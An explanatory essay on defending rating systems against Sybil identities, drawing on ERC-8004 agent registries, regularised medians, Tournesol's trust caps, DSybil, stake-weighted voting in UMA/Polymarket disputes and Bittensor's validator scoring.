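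Some agents had both flagged and unflagged ratings, so the researchers could compare their scores with and without the flagged ones. On Ethereum, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11.0 points, as one would expect if attackers were promoting agents. The effect was strongest among agents that a client might hire, meaning those with a valid description file and at least one declared service. Flagged raters had rated 81 per cent of these agents, and removing their ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points.

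On the other two chains, removing the Sybil ratings raised scores. The median rise was 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base, where the mean rise was 5.2. Competitors trying to damage one another could cause this, but there are simpler explanations. Many ratings of 70 lower the score of any agent whose other raters gave it 90, even if the sender didn't intend it. On Base, many raters used scales with a maximum of 1. All 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" were 0, and all 957 tagged "miner-vouch" were 1. Averaging such values with scores out of 100 lowers the result, and deleting them raises it again.

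### Why a median would not repair the scores

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean. They also recommend setting limits on each rater and each principal, and linking ratings to real transactions. The median would keep a single extreme value from distorting the score, but it would do little about the false ratings already in the registries.

If every rating of an agent is false, the contamination fraction is 1 and the attacker chooses the median. By the study's count, this was true of 86.8 per cent of rated agents on Base. A median has nothing to correct for agents with no flagged ratings. It can therefore help only agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, which made up 10.5 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum, 3.6 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 9.4 per cent on Base. Even for these agents, the median is reliable only if the flagged ratings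 are in the minority.

Many agents have too few ratings for a majority to mean much. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by OB-David, reports a separate count of Ethereum agents up to 9 June. About 95 per cent had no raters, and 89 per cent of the rest had exactly one, so two false ratings would form a majority.

Sybil ratings can move a median more easily than a capped mean. Suppose twelve honest ratings lie between 65 and 75 and average 70. Raising their capped mean to 90 takes 24 Sybil ratings of 100, but raising their median to 100 takes only 13, a bare majority.

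The ratings also use different scales, and no choice of average fixes this. On Base, 732 ratings tagged "revenues" record sums of money, with a mean of about 1,640. Averaging within one tag does not always help, because people use the same tag in different ways. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, so some raters evidently scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

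### More identities since May

The number of registered identities has kept growing. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. Zhang and colleagues put the number of agents registered on blockchains above 550,000 by October. BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of the identities in August but 2 per cent of the ratings, while Base had 79 per cent of the ratings.

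These totals do not show how fast the number of ratings grew after May, because Jin and colleagues took their figures from a public interface to the registries, while Xiong and colleagues read the blockchains' own records. For BNB Smart Chain, the August count of 11,705 ratings is less than half the May count, although the registry never deletes a rating.

Registrations also do not measure the number of working agents or of principals. In May, only 3 per cent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had both a valid description file and a declared service. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 48 per cent of all agents, and one per cent of the owners' wallets held 58.5 per cent of the agents.

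Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, studied the first 10,000 Ethereum agents up to 9 April and found that only 628 had received any rating and that one rater had written 65.8 per cent of all the ratings. OB-David found that agents on Ethereum rarely rated each other and that most ratings came from ordinary wallets.

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and recommended changes for its next revision. Much of the recent discussion in the thread on *ERC-8004* has been about the Validation Registry, for example how a validator could prove which software an agent ran. In October, Zhang and colleagues still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard and took their figure for its share of Sybils from the May measurements.

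## Capping the influence of each rater and of all unknown raters together

The median's guarantee depends on the share of false ratings, which the attacker controls. Another guarantee limits how far each rater can move a score, regardless of how many raters are honest. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, developed it for sites with so many items that most people rate only a few. Some items on these sites have no honest ratings, so a median cannot protect them.

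### A limit on each rater

Allouah and colleagues call a scoring method L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one rater changes each score by at most L, the influence bound. So m false raters can move a score by at most m × L from what the honest ratings alone would give.

The limit on each rater's influence must hold whatever ratings the others have entered, and neither the mean nor the median guarantees this. On an unlimited scale, as in the ERC-8004 registries, one rating can move the mean by any amount. On a five-star scale, the effect of one rating on the mean shrinks as ratings accumulate, but adding a five-star rating to an item with a single one-star rating still raises its mean from 1 to 3.

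When honest opinion is split, the median can cross the whole scale, and one rater may be enough to cause the jump. If 500 buyers give a product one star and 500 give it five, one more five-star rating moves the median from 3 to 5 but the mean only from 3 to 3.002.

### The regularised median

To remove these jumps, Allouah and colleagues add a term to the calculation of the median. The ordinary median of ratings x₁, x₂ and so on is the value z that minimises the sum of the distances |z − xᵢ|. Their quadratically regularised median minimises

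z²/(2L) + Σ|z − xᵢ|.

The added term pulls the score towards 0, which is the score of an item without ratings. On a five-star site, 0 could stand for three stars.

At the minimum, the pulls on z balance. Each rating above z pulls it up with a force of one and each rating below pulls it down with a force of one, however far away the rating is. The added term pulls z back towards 0 with a force of z/L. If no rating is exactly at z, the balance gives

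z = L × (number of ratings above z − number below z).

One more rater changes the net pull by at most one unit. The restoring force grows by one unit for every L that the score moves, so the pulls balance again after the score moves by at most L. The proof for the general case uses the same two facts.

Suppose L is 0.1 and 20 honest raters all give an item 0.3. Their pull outweighs the restoring force of 3, so the score is 0.3. An attacker then adds ratings of 1, the top of the scale.

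| False raters | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 21 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Up to the 23rd false rater, the honest ratings and the restoring force keep the score at 0.3. Each false rater after that adds 0.1 until the score reaches 1. To raise the score to τ when n honest raters agree on a lower one, an attacker needs about n + τ/L identities, or 30 here. Controlling the ordinary median takes 21. The influence bound therefore requires nine more identities, which cost less than four cents in total at the BNB Smart Chain gas fee of 0.42 cents.

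The cap makes more difference where honest ratings are few or divided. If an item has no honest ratings, one false rating of 1 sets an ordinary median to 1, but it takes ten to set the regularised median to 1. If ten honest raters give an item −1 and ten give it 1, the regularised median is 0 and each false rating of 1 raises it by 0.1, so the attacker achieves the full m × L. The first false rating moves the ordinary median of the same ratings from 0 to 1.

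If each rater can move a score by at most L, then m identities can together move it by up to m × L, which grows in proportion to m. An attacker who wants to move a score by τ needs at least τ/L identities, at a cost of cτ/L, where c is the cost of one identity. If identities are free, this cost is zero for any L. The limit on each rater's influence sets a minimum cost for moving a score by a given amount, even on an item that nobody else has rated, but it doesn't limit the total damage.

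### What a small influence bound costs honest raters

An operator could try to make the attack more expensive by lowering L. Suppose that lifting an agent's score from 0 to 0.5 is worth 70 cents to its owner, the amount that the median paid agent on Base had received. At 0.27 cents per rating, the attack stops being profitable once it needs 259 ratings, which requires an L of about 0.002. The same limit applies to honest raters, so 259 of them would have to agree before an agent that deserved a 0.5 received it. Rated agents on Base averaged 4.3 ratings, and that many honest ratings could move a score by less than 0.01.

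Allouah and colleagues face the same trade-off in Mehestan, their full scoring method. Mehestan also deals with raters who use different scales, a problem in the ERC-8004 registries that no choice of average could fix. It first rescales each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1. It then compares each pair of people on the items both have rated, stretches and shifts each person's scale to match the others, and takes the regularised median of the adjusted ratings. An attacker could use the matching step to distort honest people's scales, so Mehestan caps each rater's influence there too.

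If all raters agree about the items and differ only in their scales, Mehestan recovers the common opinion once each item has enough ratings. A sufficient number is 8r²/L, where r is the largest difference between two items' true scores divided by the smallest. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, r is 4, so with L at 0.1, 1,280 ratings per item are enough. This number comes from a proof, and fewer ratings may be enough in practice. It is inversely proportional to L, so making the bound ten times tighter multiplies it by ten. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

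The experiments used artificial data with 150 voters and 300 items. Each honest voter scored about 8 per cent of the items, while the malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, covering every item. Mehestan with L at 0.1 withstood the malicious voters better than the same method without a cap, and was only slightly less accurate when there were none.

For sites that prefer a mean, the same paper gives a version that limits each rating's influence. It pulls in any rating that lies too far from the regularised median, then averages the results. The permitted distance grows with the number of ratings, so on a scale from −1 to 1 with L at 0.1, the result equals the ordinary mean once there are 80 ratings. By then, a single rating can move the mean by at most about 0.025, even without the limit. But false ratings count towards the 80, so if an attacker supplies most of them, the result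 is an ordinary mean of mostly false ratings.

### A limit on all unknown accounts together

Capping the combined influence of all unknown accounts removes the attacker's benefit from opening more of them. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with such a cap, which has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. By September 2024, more than 10,000 users had compared over 35,000 videos. Solidago turns each user's comparisons into scores, then combines the scores of all users.

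Tournesol gives every account a trust score between 0 and 1. Accounts with an email address from a domain where nobody can easily obtain many addresses, such as who.int, get a score of 1. Accounts with an address from a free provider such as Proton start at 0.

On each video, Solidago adds up the trust of the accounts that rated it. Call the total T. It then raises the weight of the less trusted accounts to a common minimum, which may be as high as 1, but the extra weight that it hands out in this way cannot exceed

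2 + 0.1T.

If ten fully trusted users have rated a video, the allowance is 3. Three unknown accounts then have a weight of 1 each, and 3,000 unknown accounts have 0.001 each. (A private rating, which outsiders cannot audit, counts half.)

If all trusted raters are honest and an attacker uses the whole allowance, the attacker's share of the weight is (2 + 0.1T)/(2 + 1.1T).

| Trusted weight on the video (T) | Allowance for other accounts | Largest false share |
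|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 52% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 23% |
| 100 | 12.0 | 11% |

The false share falls below one half when 2 + 0.1T is less than T, so T must exceed 2/0.9, or about 2.2. Three fully trusted raters are therefore enough to meet the condition for the median's guarantee, however many accounts the attacker opens. With two or fewer, unknown accounts can still form a majority, so the cap works only if the site already has enough raters it trusts.

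Tournesol aims for the weighted 20th percentile of the scores rather than the median, to favour videos that nearly everyone finds good. An attacker therefore needs only a fifth of the weight to drag a video's score down, and the cap keeps attackers below that share only if the trusted weight exceeds about 13. Promoting a video takes four fifths of the weight, which a single trusted rater is enough to prevent.

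The influence bound still holds where trusted raters are too few. Tournesol sets L to 0.1 per unit of weight, so all the unknown accounts together can move a video by at most 0.1 × (2 + 0.1T) from the score that trusted users alone would give it. For a video without trusted raters, this limit is 0.2, or about 20 points on the site's displayed scale from −100 to 100. Unlike m × L, it does not grow with the number of accounts the attacker opens.

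The cap still lets an attacker dilute the ratings of honest newcomers. Suppose ten trusted raters and ten honest users without trust rate a video. The users without trust share a total weight of 3, so each gets 0.3. If an attacker adds 1,000 accounts, 1,010 accounts share that total, and the honest newcomers' combined weight falls from 3 to about 0.03.

### Vouching for new users

A site could let trusted users vouch for others, so that people without the right email address can gain influence over the ratings. If every vouch passed on a fixed amount of trust, one dishonest user could vouch for any number of Sybil identities. If users had to split a fixed amount among everyone they vouched for, each new vouch would take trust away from the earlier ones, and users might stop vouching.

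Solidago's compromise, an algorithm called LipschiTrust, treats every user as having already vouched for five imaginary people. A fully trusted user who vouches for one real person therefore splits their trust six ways. LipschiTrust also reduces the trust passed through each vouch by a fifth, so this person receives 0.8/6, or about 0.13. If the user vouches for five real people, each receives 0.08. The total that the user passes on directly is always less than 0.8, however many people they vouch for. Recipients can pass on some of their trust in turn, and no account's trust can exceed 1.

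Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can change the trust of all other accounts by at most

β/(1 − β) × the user's own trust,

where β is the share that survives each step, here 0.8. The factor is 4, the sum of 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on. A dishonest user with full trust can come close to this limit. If the user vouches for 1,000 Sybil identities that all vouch for one another, they end up with a combined trust of 3.9.

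A single corrupt member of the trusted group can have a weight of almost 5 on a video, including the member's own rating. Once the allowance for unknown accounts is added, honest raters keep a majority only if their trusted weight is above 8.3, compared with 2.2 when nobody in the trusted group is corrupt. Each further corrupt member raises the requirement by about 6. An attacker who can bribe trusted users or steal their accounts therefore faces a new identity cost, the price of a trusted account. The system's security depends on keeping that price high, for instance by tying trust to verified people.

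Hoang and colleagues also tested the system in simulations where untrustworthy users gave scores opposite to those of honest users. A small L gave better results when there were many untrustworthy users, and a larger L when there were few. The simulations assumed that all initially trusted users were honest.

### Influence earned from a record of good ratings

A site can also let raters start with very little influence and earn more. In 2007 Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed such a method, the influence limiter, for systems that recommend items based on other people's ratings. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the method and a later theorem about the information lost by limiting influence.

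The influence limiter processes ratings in the order they arrive. Suppose it predicts that a user will give a film 3.5 stars, and a rater's five stars raise the prediction to 3.7. The rater earns credit if the user later gives the film five stars, because the rating reduced the error, and loses credit if the user gives it two. The limiter scales down each rating's effect so that the damage it could do never exceeds the credit the rater has earned so far, plus a small starting allowance.

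To limit the net damage from S Sybil identities to B, the operator gives each newcomer an allowance of B/S. This limit holds whatever share of the raters the Sybil identities make up. An attacker can earn credit with useful ratings and then use it to submit false ones, but the useful ratings offset the damage.

The limiter also scales down honest newcomers' ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information it discards from each honest rater, across all the items they rate, is at most of the order of log(S/B). A logarithm could arise if, for example, a rater's influence can at most double with each useful rating. A rater who starts at a thousandth of full influence then needs at least ten such ratings to reach it, and one who starts at a millionth needs at least twenty.

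In 2008 they proved that no other method can do better, apart from a constant factor. Any recommender that limits the damage from S identities to B must, in the worst case, discard on the order of log(S/B) of information from each honest rater. The proof considers attackers who rate at random. A recommender needs many ratings to tell an informed person from a lucky guesser, and until it has them it must limit the influence of both. The loss grows without limit as S does, so a recommender that withstands an unlimited number of Sybil identities must discard all the information from honest raters.

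The theorem's result is more favourable when identities are cheap but not free. An attacker with a budget of V can afford V/c identities, so the operator needs protection against that many, and the loss per honest rater is of the order of log(V/(cB)). If the cost of an identity falls to a thousandth of its value, the loss rises only by a constant amount, roughly ten more doublings in the simple case above. The operator still has to choose S in advance, just as the user of a robust average has to assume a contamination fraction. However, if S is too low by a factor of two, the damage only about doubles, whereas an attacker with more than half of the ratings controls a median completely.

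The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might enter ratings that mislead the system about later items, which Resnick and Sami name as the main gap in their method. The method also needs other users to rate the same items afterwards, because those ratings determine who earns credit.

### Sybil voters by the billion

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) applies the same idea to sites where items are either good or bad, such as the news site Digg. For each user, such as Alice, the system keeps a separate record of how much to trust each voter, starting at zero. Voters can only recommend items. To choose an item for Alice, DSybil adds up her trust in each item's voters. It recommends an item whose total reaches a threshold, or a random item if none does.

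Alice then reports whether the item was good. If it was bad, DSybil halves her trust in everyone who voted for it. If it was good and had been below the threshold, DSybil splits a small fixed amount of trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of all the item's voters. If it was good and had already reached the threshold, trust doesn't change, because DSybil would have found the item without more help. Sybil identities therefore gain no trust by voting for items that are already popular.

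Yu and colleagues rejected a trial period for new voters. If a site trusts an identity after ten good votes, an attacker can cast ten good votes and then cheat. Giving every newcomer a little trust does not work either, because an attacker can keep introducing newcomers. DSybil instead divides a fixed amount of trust among newcomers, so a crowd of new Sybil identities receives no more in total than one newcomer would.

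A large crowd of Sybil identities does delay honest voters. An honest voter who shares the first award with ten billion of them starts with a ten-billionth of the threshold and needs about 33 doublings to reach it. The number of bad recommendations Alice receives is therefore at most of the order of D log M. Here M is the largest number of Sybil identities that vote on any one item, and D is the number of honest voters with Alice's tastes who together cover a large part of the good items, such as 60 per cent. If the number of voters on an item rises from a thousand to ten billion, the bound only about triples. Yu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

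In a test on a year of data from Digg, with ten billion Sybil voters on every item and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12 per cent of DSybil's recommendations were bad. For a user who had been using the system for a month before the attack began, the figure was 4 per cent. No robust average could come close to this, because only about one voter in eight million was honest.

DSybil still needs a limit on M, which it gets by requiring computing work for each identity. Once the votes on an item pass a set number, such as a billion, every voter has to solve a puzzle that takes a computer one minute, and repeat this each week. A computer that works all week can then keep up about 10,000 identities, so ten billion votes take a million computers. This small amount of work per identity is enough because M affects DSybil's bound only through its logarithm.

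These results require Alice to return often, try many items and report on them. They also require some honest voters who share her tastes and vote regularly. DSybil does not handle five-star ratings, and it produces no public score because the trust it assigns to voters is specific to Alice. Someone who hires an agent once, from a registry where most raters are unknown, has no record from which to learn whom to trust.

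### Newcomers pay for cheap identities

All the systems above put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. In Solidago, a crowd of false accounts can dilute their weight. The influence limiter starts them with almost no influence, and DSybil starts them with none. Economists had earlier found that some disadvantage for newcomers is unavoidable when people can change their names freely.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied people who repeatedly meet at random and can either cooperate or cheat. A player with a bad reputation can return under a new name. Suppose cheating brings in ten dollars. If the others treat newcomers as well as established players, a cheat can take the ten dollars, change names and lose nothing. Preventing this requires treating newcomers badly enough that they lose at least ten dollars. Honest newcomers bear the same loss, because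 nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick call this paying one's dues.

They proved that, in a large population where players live for a limited time and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to switch.) The theorem does not apply directly to rating systems, because its players trade with each other and do not rate third parties, but the reasoning carries over. If a new account has as much influence as an old one, an attacker whose accounts have lost their influence can open more.

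*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network in which computers train a shared model without a central server. It imposes these dues on new identities, but may set them too low. A new identity must wait 100 cycles before it can coordinate the averaging of results or take part in the most important votes. Identities with fewer than ten interactions cannot take part in sensitive operations.

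However, a new identity starts with a reputation of 0.5 out of 1, and the averaging step weights each contribution by reputation. Two new identities with ordinary amounts of data therefore count as much as one with a perfect record if the network selects them to take part. In a test with the number of Sybil identities fixed at 300, reputation-weighted voting gave the correct result 84.2 per cent of the time.

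A long record does not remove the need for an identity cost either. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, argues that rate limits, and rules that make reputation easier to lose than to gain, work only if identities cost something. A limit of ten ratings a day does not restrain somebody who can open a thousand accounts. Prost's design uses the lowest of several reputation signals. In simulations with artificial data, this rule lowered the rank of networks of false identities once they went beyond small-scale manipulation, but it also made honest accounts' ranks match the quality of their work less closely.

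Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to spare newcomers from distrust. One is to give out free names that nobody can replace, so that cheats cannot start again, but this requires a way to limit each person to one name. The other is to charge a fee for each new name. If the fee is more than a cheat could gain with the name, others can trust newcomers from the start, but it also keeps out honest people who expect to gain little from taking part.

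## Weighting ratings by stake

A refundable deposit is easier on honest newcomers than a fee for each new account. Each rater locks up some money or tokens, called a stake, and their rating counts in proportion to it. An attacker can still open any number of accounts but has to divide the same stake among them.

### The stake-weighted median

The stake-weighted median is the rating with half of the total stake on each side, rather than half of the ratings. Suppose each of the seller's seven honest customers stakes $100 on a rating. The competitor also has $100, divides it among 50 accounts and gives one star from each. The ordinary median falls from 4 to 1, but the stake-weighted median stays at 4 because only $100 of the $800 staked is on one-star ratings. To choose the score, the competitor would have to stake $700, as much as all the honest customers together.

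As long as an attacker has less stake on an item than the honest raters combined, the stake-weighted median lies between the lowest and highest honest ratings, however many accounts the attacker uses. The proof is the same as for the ordinary median, with dollars in place of accounts. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026) proves a similar result for services that combine prices from several markets into one price. To move their weighted median to a chosen price, an attacker has to move markets that together hold at least half of the weight, and moving any of them only part of the way does not help.

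As with the ordinary median, an attacker can shift the score with less stake than they would need to control it. If honest opinion is spread evenly across the stake, an attacker with half as much stake as the honest raters combined moves the score as far as 50 false ratings would move the median of 100 honest ones.

Nobody can work out the contamination fraction from the ratings, but anyone can add up the total stake on an item, H + A. If the score lies outside the range of honest opinion, A must be at least as large as H, so at least half of the total stake is behind false ratings. A score with $1 million of stake is therefore either within the honest range or backed by at least $500,000 of an attacker's money. The total does not show which, but unlike a count of accounts, it gives the minimum capital that a false score needs, without the site having to check anyone's identity.

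### Why weight must be proportional to stake

Proportional weights give wealthy raters more influence. One rater with $10,000 outweighs 99 raters with $100 each. Using the square root of the stake reduces this advantage, but an attacker can again gain weight by adding accounts. One account with 100 units weighs 10, while 100 accounts with one unit each weigh 100 together. In general, 100 units split equally among k accounts weigh 10√k, which has no limit if accounts may be arbitrarily small.

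Weights that grow faster than stake have the opposite problem, because they reward raters for pooling their stakes. If weight is the square of stake, 100 units weigh 10,000 in one account but only 100 when split evenly among a hundred accounts. Two raters with 10 units each have a combined weight of 200, which doubles if they pool their stakes. An attacker with 100 units in one account also outweighs 99 honest raters with 10 units each, although the honest raters together have almost ten times as much stake.

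For splitting or merging stakes to make no difference, the weight of a + b units must equal the weight of a units plus the weight of b units. Two units then weigh twice as much as one, and half a unit weighs half as much. If weights cannot be negative, weight must be a constant times the stake.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved a related theorem about Bitcoin, which rewards people called miners for computing work. They looked for ways to divide a fixed reward that ignore miners' names and give miners nothing extra for splitting their computing power among accounts or pooling it with others. If miners care only about their average reward, dividing it in proportion to computing power is the only rule that meets these conditions and pays out the whole sum. Dividing it in proportion to the square root of computing power would reward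 splitting, while using the square would reward pooling.

Some designers accept a rule that rewards pooling because it discourages Sybils. *FairWave* (2026), a protocol by which computers agree on a shared record, selects computers using a weight that is partly proportional to stake and partly proportional to stake to the power 1.5. In its worked example, someone who owns all the stake and splits it among 100 accounts loses 30 per cent of that weight. By the same formula, someone who owns one per cent of the stake and splits it in the same way loses only about 4 per cent, while 100 equal holders who together own all the stake would gain 43 per cent by merging.

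### Capital needed and money lost

The $1 million that an attacker needs against $1 million of honest stake is not what the attack costs, because the attacker gets the stake back. Borrowing the money for one day at 5 per cent a year costs $1,000,000 × 0.05/365, or about $137. If the site can confiscate stakes, the expected cost is

A × (rt + pf),

where r is the daily interest rate, t the number of days the site holds the stake, p the chance that it confiscates anything and f the share that it takes.

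| Terms for a stake of $1 million | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Returned after one day | $137 |
| Returned after 30 days | $4,110 |
| Returned after a year | $50,000 |
| Held for 30 days, with a 1% chance of losing it all | $14,110 |
| Held for 30 days, with certain loss of it all | $1,004,110 |

The capital requirement excludes attackers who cannot raise $1 million, since most lenders require collateral. But some blockchain lenders require none if the borrower repays within the same transaction, so a site has to hold stakes for longer than one transaction.

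Even the capital requirement is weak at small sums. The median paid agent on Base had received 70 cents, which would cover a day's interest on about $5,100. An attacker may also be able to use one deposit for many items. If the site lets the same $1 million back ratings on 100 items, a day's interest comes to $1.37 per item.

Supporters of stake weighting reply that attackers reduce the value of their own holdings. If the site requires stakes in its own token and the token loses a tenth of its value when people discover the fraud, an attacker who bought $1 million of it loses $100,000. An attacker who borrowed the tokens avoids this loss, because they repay the debt in tokens and the lender bears the fall in price.

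Longer lock-ups cost both attackers and honest raters more. A customer who locks up $100 for a year gives up $5 of interest and earns nothing by reviewing a seller honestly, whereas an attacker expects a profit. A site may therefore have to pay its raters to get honest people to stake money.

### Forfeiture needs an independent judge

Confiscating a stake makes an attack cost far more than lost interest does, but someone has to establish that the rating was false. Many blockchains can confiscate a stake without asking anyone's opinion, because when an account signs two contradictory versions of the record, its signatures prove the offense.

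*Permissionless Consensus* (2023), a theoretical study of such networks, calls a protocol accountable if it can trace a failure to accounts that held a large amount of stake, even if they no longer hold it. To be able to confiscate that stake, a network must therefore keep it locked until the time for complaints has passed.

A false five-star rating doesn't contradict anything else the rater has signed, so the site needs information from outside the vote, such as a delivery record or its own test of the product, to show that the rating is false. If the site checks one item in a hundred and takes the whole stake behind any false rating, an attacker who stakes $1 million on one false rating expects to lose $10,000.

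A simpler rule is to punish raters who disagree with the majority, but it doesn't punish an attacker who holds most of the stake. Suppose honest raters have staked $400,000 and an attacker $600,000, and the losing side forfeits a tenth of its stake. The honest raters lose $40,000, and the attacker's share of the remaining stake rises from 60 to 62.5 per cent.

The rule also gives honest voters a reason to predict which answer will win, because a voter who suspects that a false answer will win does better by voting for it.

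### The Polymarket vote of March 2025

When bettors dispute a result on Polymarket, a website where people bet on news events, it uses a rule of this kind through UMA, a service that settles questions by a vote among the holders of its token. Someone first proposes an answer, which stands if nobody challenges it within a set time. After two challenges, the question goes to the token holders, whose votes count in proportion to their tokens. For a yes-or-no question, the majority answer is the stake-weighted median of the votes, counted as ones and zeros. As the essay *Strange Judges* explains, UMA fines voters in the minority.

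Polymarket users bet about $7 million on whether Donald Trump would secure a minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of March 2025. The market settled as "yes" on 25 March although nobody had confirmed a deal, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. The news site ForkLog cited a report by the journalist Colin Wu that a single holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, about a quarter of all the votes. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that a holder called BornTooLate.eth, who had about 1.3 million tokens, voted "yes". UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack. Polymarket conceded that the market had settled too soon but, according to Cryptonewz, did not consider this a "market failure" that called for refunds.

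The three accounts gave their owner no more weight than one would have, so stake weighting worked as intended against Sybils. If the reported quarter is right, the owner also lacked a majority, so "yes" needed support from other voters. Those voters may have believed in the answer, or they may have expected it to win and wanted to avoid the fine. It is impossible to tell which from the vote totals.

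### Bribes and bets

An attacker can also bribe other stakeholders to vote falsely. Suppose each voter in the majority earns $10 and the others earn nothing. The attacker promises $11 to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. If most people vote honestly, a false vote earns $11 and an honest one $10. If most people vote falsely, a false vote earns $10 and an honest one nothing. Voting falsely pays better in both cases, and if everyone does so, the false answer wins and the attacker pays nobody. Cryptocurrency researchers call this the P + epsilon attack.

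The briber still needs enough money in reserve to make the promise believable, and has to promise more if the minority also forfeits stake. Voters may refuse out of honesty or because they hold the token for the long term. Another defence is to hide the votes until voting closes. UMA said in a June 2025 article that its "commit-reveal" system prevents collusion. In such systems, voters submit sealed votes and open them only after voting closes, so nobody can copy a large holder's vote from the record. But voters can still agree on an answer beforehand, and a briber can pay once the votes are open.

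Voters who have bet on the outcome can have a reason to vote dishonestly even if nobody bribes them. According to a summary in The Defiant (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in May 2026 linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. These links do not prove that anyone voted dishonestly, but any voter whose bet is larger than the fine has a reason to.

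In the months after the minerals dispute of March 2025, UMA and Polymarket changed the steps that come before a vote. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) announced that Polymarket could restrict who may propose an answer. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported 177 approved addresses, chosen partly for their past accuracy, and found 59 per cent fewer incorrect proposals and 68 per cent fewer disputes in the first month of enforcement than in the period before. Polymarket also issues clarifications, often during a dispute, to guide how voters read a question. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA* describes these as Polymarket's main way of influencing results.

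These changes give more influence to people with a good record and to Polymarket itself, but stake still decides the final vote. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), the proposal that introduced the new contract, still sends disputes to UMA's stakers. By June 2026, Polymarket had had more than 1,150 disputed markets that year, more than in all of 2025. One was a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. In July, a lawsuit alleged that the settlement process was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

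### Stake-weighted scores for AI services

Bittensor, a network that pays for AI services in its own token, applies the stake-weighted median to scores. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, each a market of up to 256 participants for one kind of task. Miners perform the task, such as generating text, and validators score their work. The scores determine how the network distributes new tokens, of which 41 per cent go to miners, 41 per cent to validators and 18 per cent to the subnet's owner.

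For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded, and cuts every higher score down to it. Suppose four validators hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of the stake and give a miner 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25. Only the first validator, with 40 per cent of the stake, gave 0.9, but the first two, with 65 per cent, gave at least 0.3, so the network reduces the 0.9 to 0.3. If the first validator held 51 per cent of the stake, its 0.9 would stand.

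However, the cut leaves low scores unchanged, and the miner's reward depends on the stake-weighted average of the scores after the cut. A minority that gives a rival zero therefore lowers the rival's average in proportion to the minority's stake. Validators also earn tokens, which they can stake to gain more weight in later rounds. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* reports simulations of this process and describes an attack in which a coalition that holds 40 per cent of the stake and supplies at least 30 per cent of the useful work can gain a majority over time when validators' scores vary widely.

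Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how stake was distributed in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest one per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, under one per cent of wallets together held enough to reach 51 per cent of the stake. These figures include miners, many of whom stake little, but even among validators alone the top one per cent held 66 per cent in the median subnet. The figures may understate concentration, because one owner may have several wallets, or overstate it, because a validator's stake may include tokens delegated by many other people.

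Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's effective stake at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from one or two per cent to about 20 per cent. They also tested weighting by the square root or logarithm of stake. All of these rules give holders more weight if they split their stake among several wallets, but the test took the existing wallets as given. Under a cap of one unit, a holder with 60 units in one wallet has a weight of 1 against 40 honest wallets with one unit each. If the holder splits the stake equally among 60 wallets, they have 60 of the total weight of 100. The limit of 256 participants per subnet would make this harder, but it would also leave fewer places for honest newcomers.

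Until February 2025, just after the study's data end, the 64 validators with the most stake decided how Bittensor divided rewards among subnets. The new system initially relied on the market price of each subnet's token, according to FalconX's *State of Bittensor*. Within a subnet, the network still scores miners by the stake-weighted median.

### Wealth and knowledge

According to its documentation, Bittensor uses a validator's stake to measure how far to trust it. The argument for this is that large holders lose the most if the network's scores become worthless, and that other holders can move their tokens to validators who judge better. But having a large stake does not make a validator good at judging translations or protein structures.

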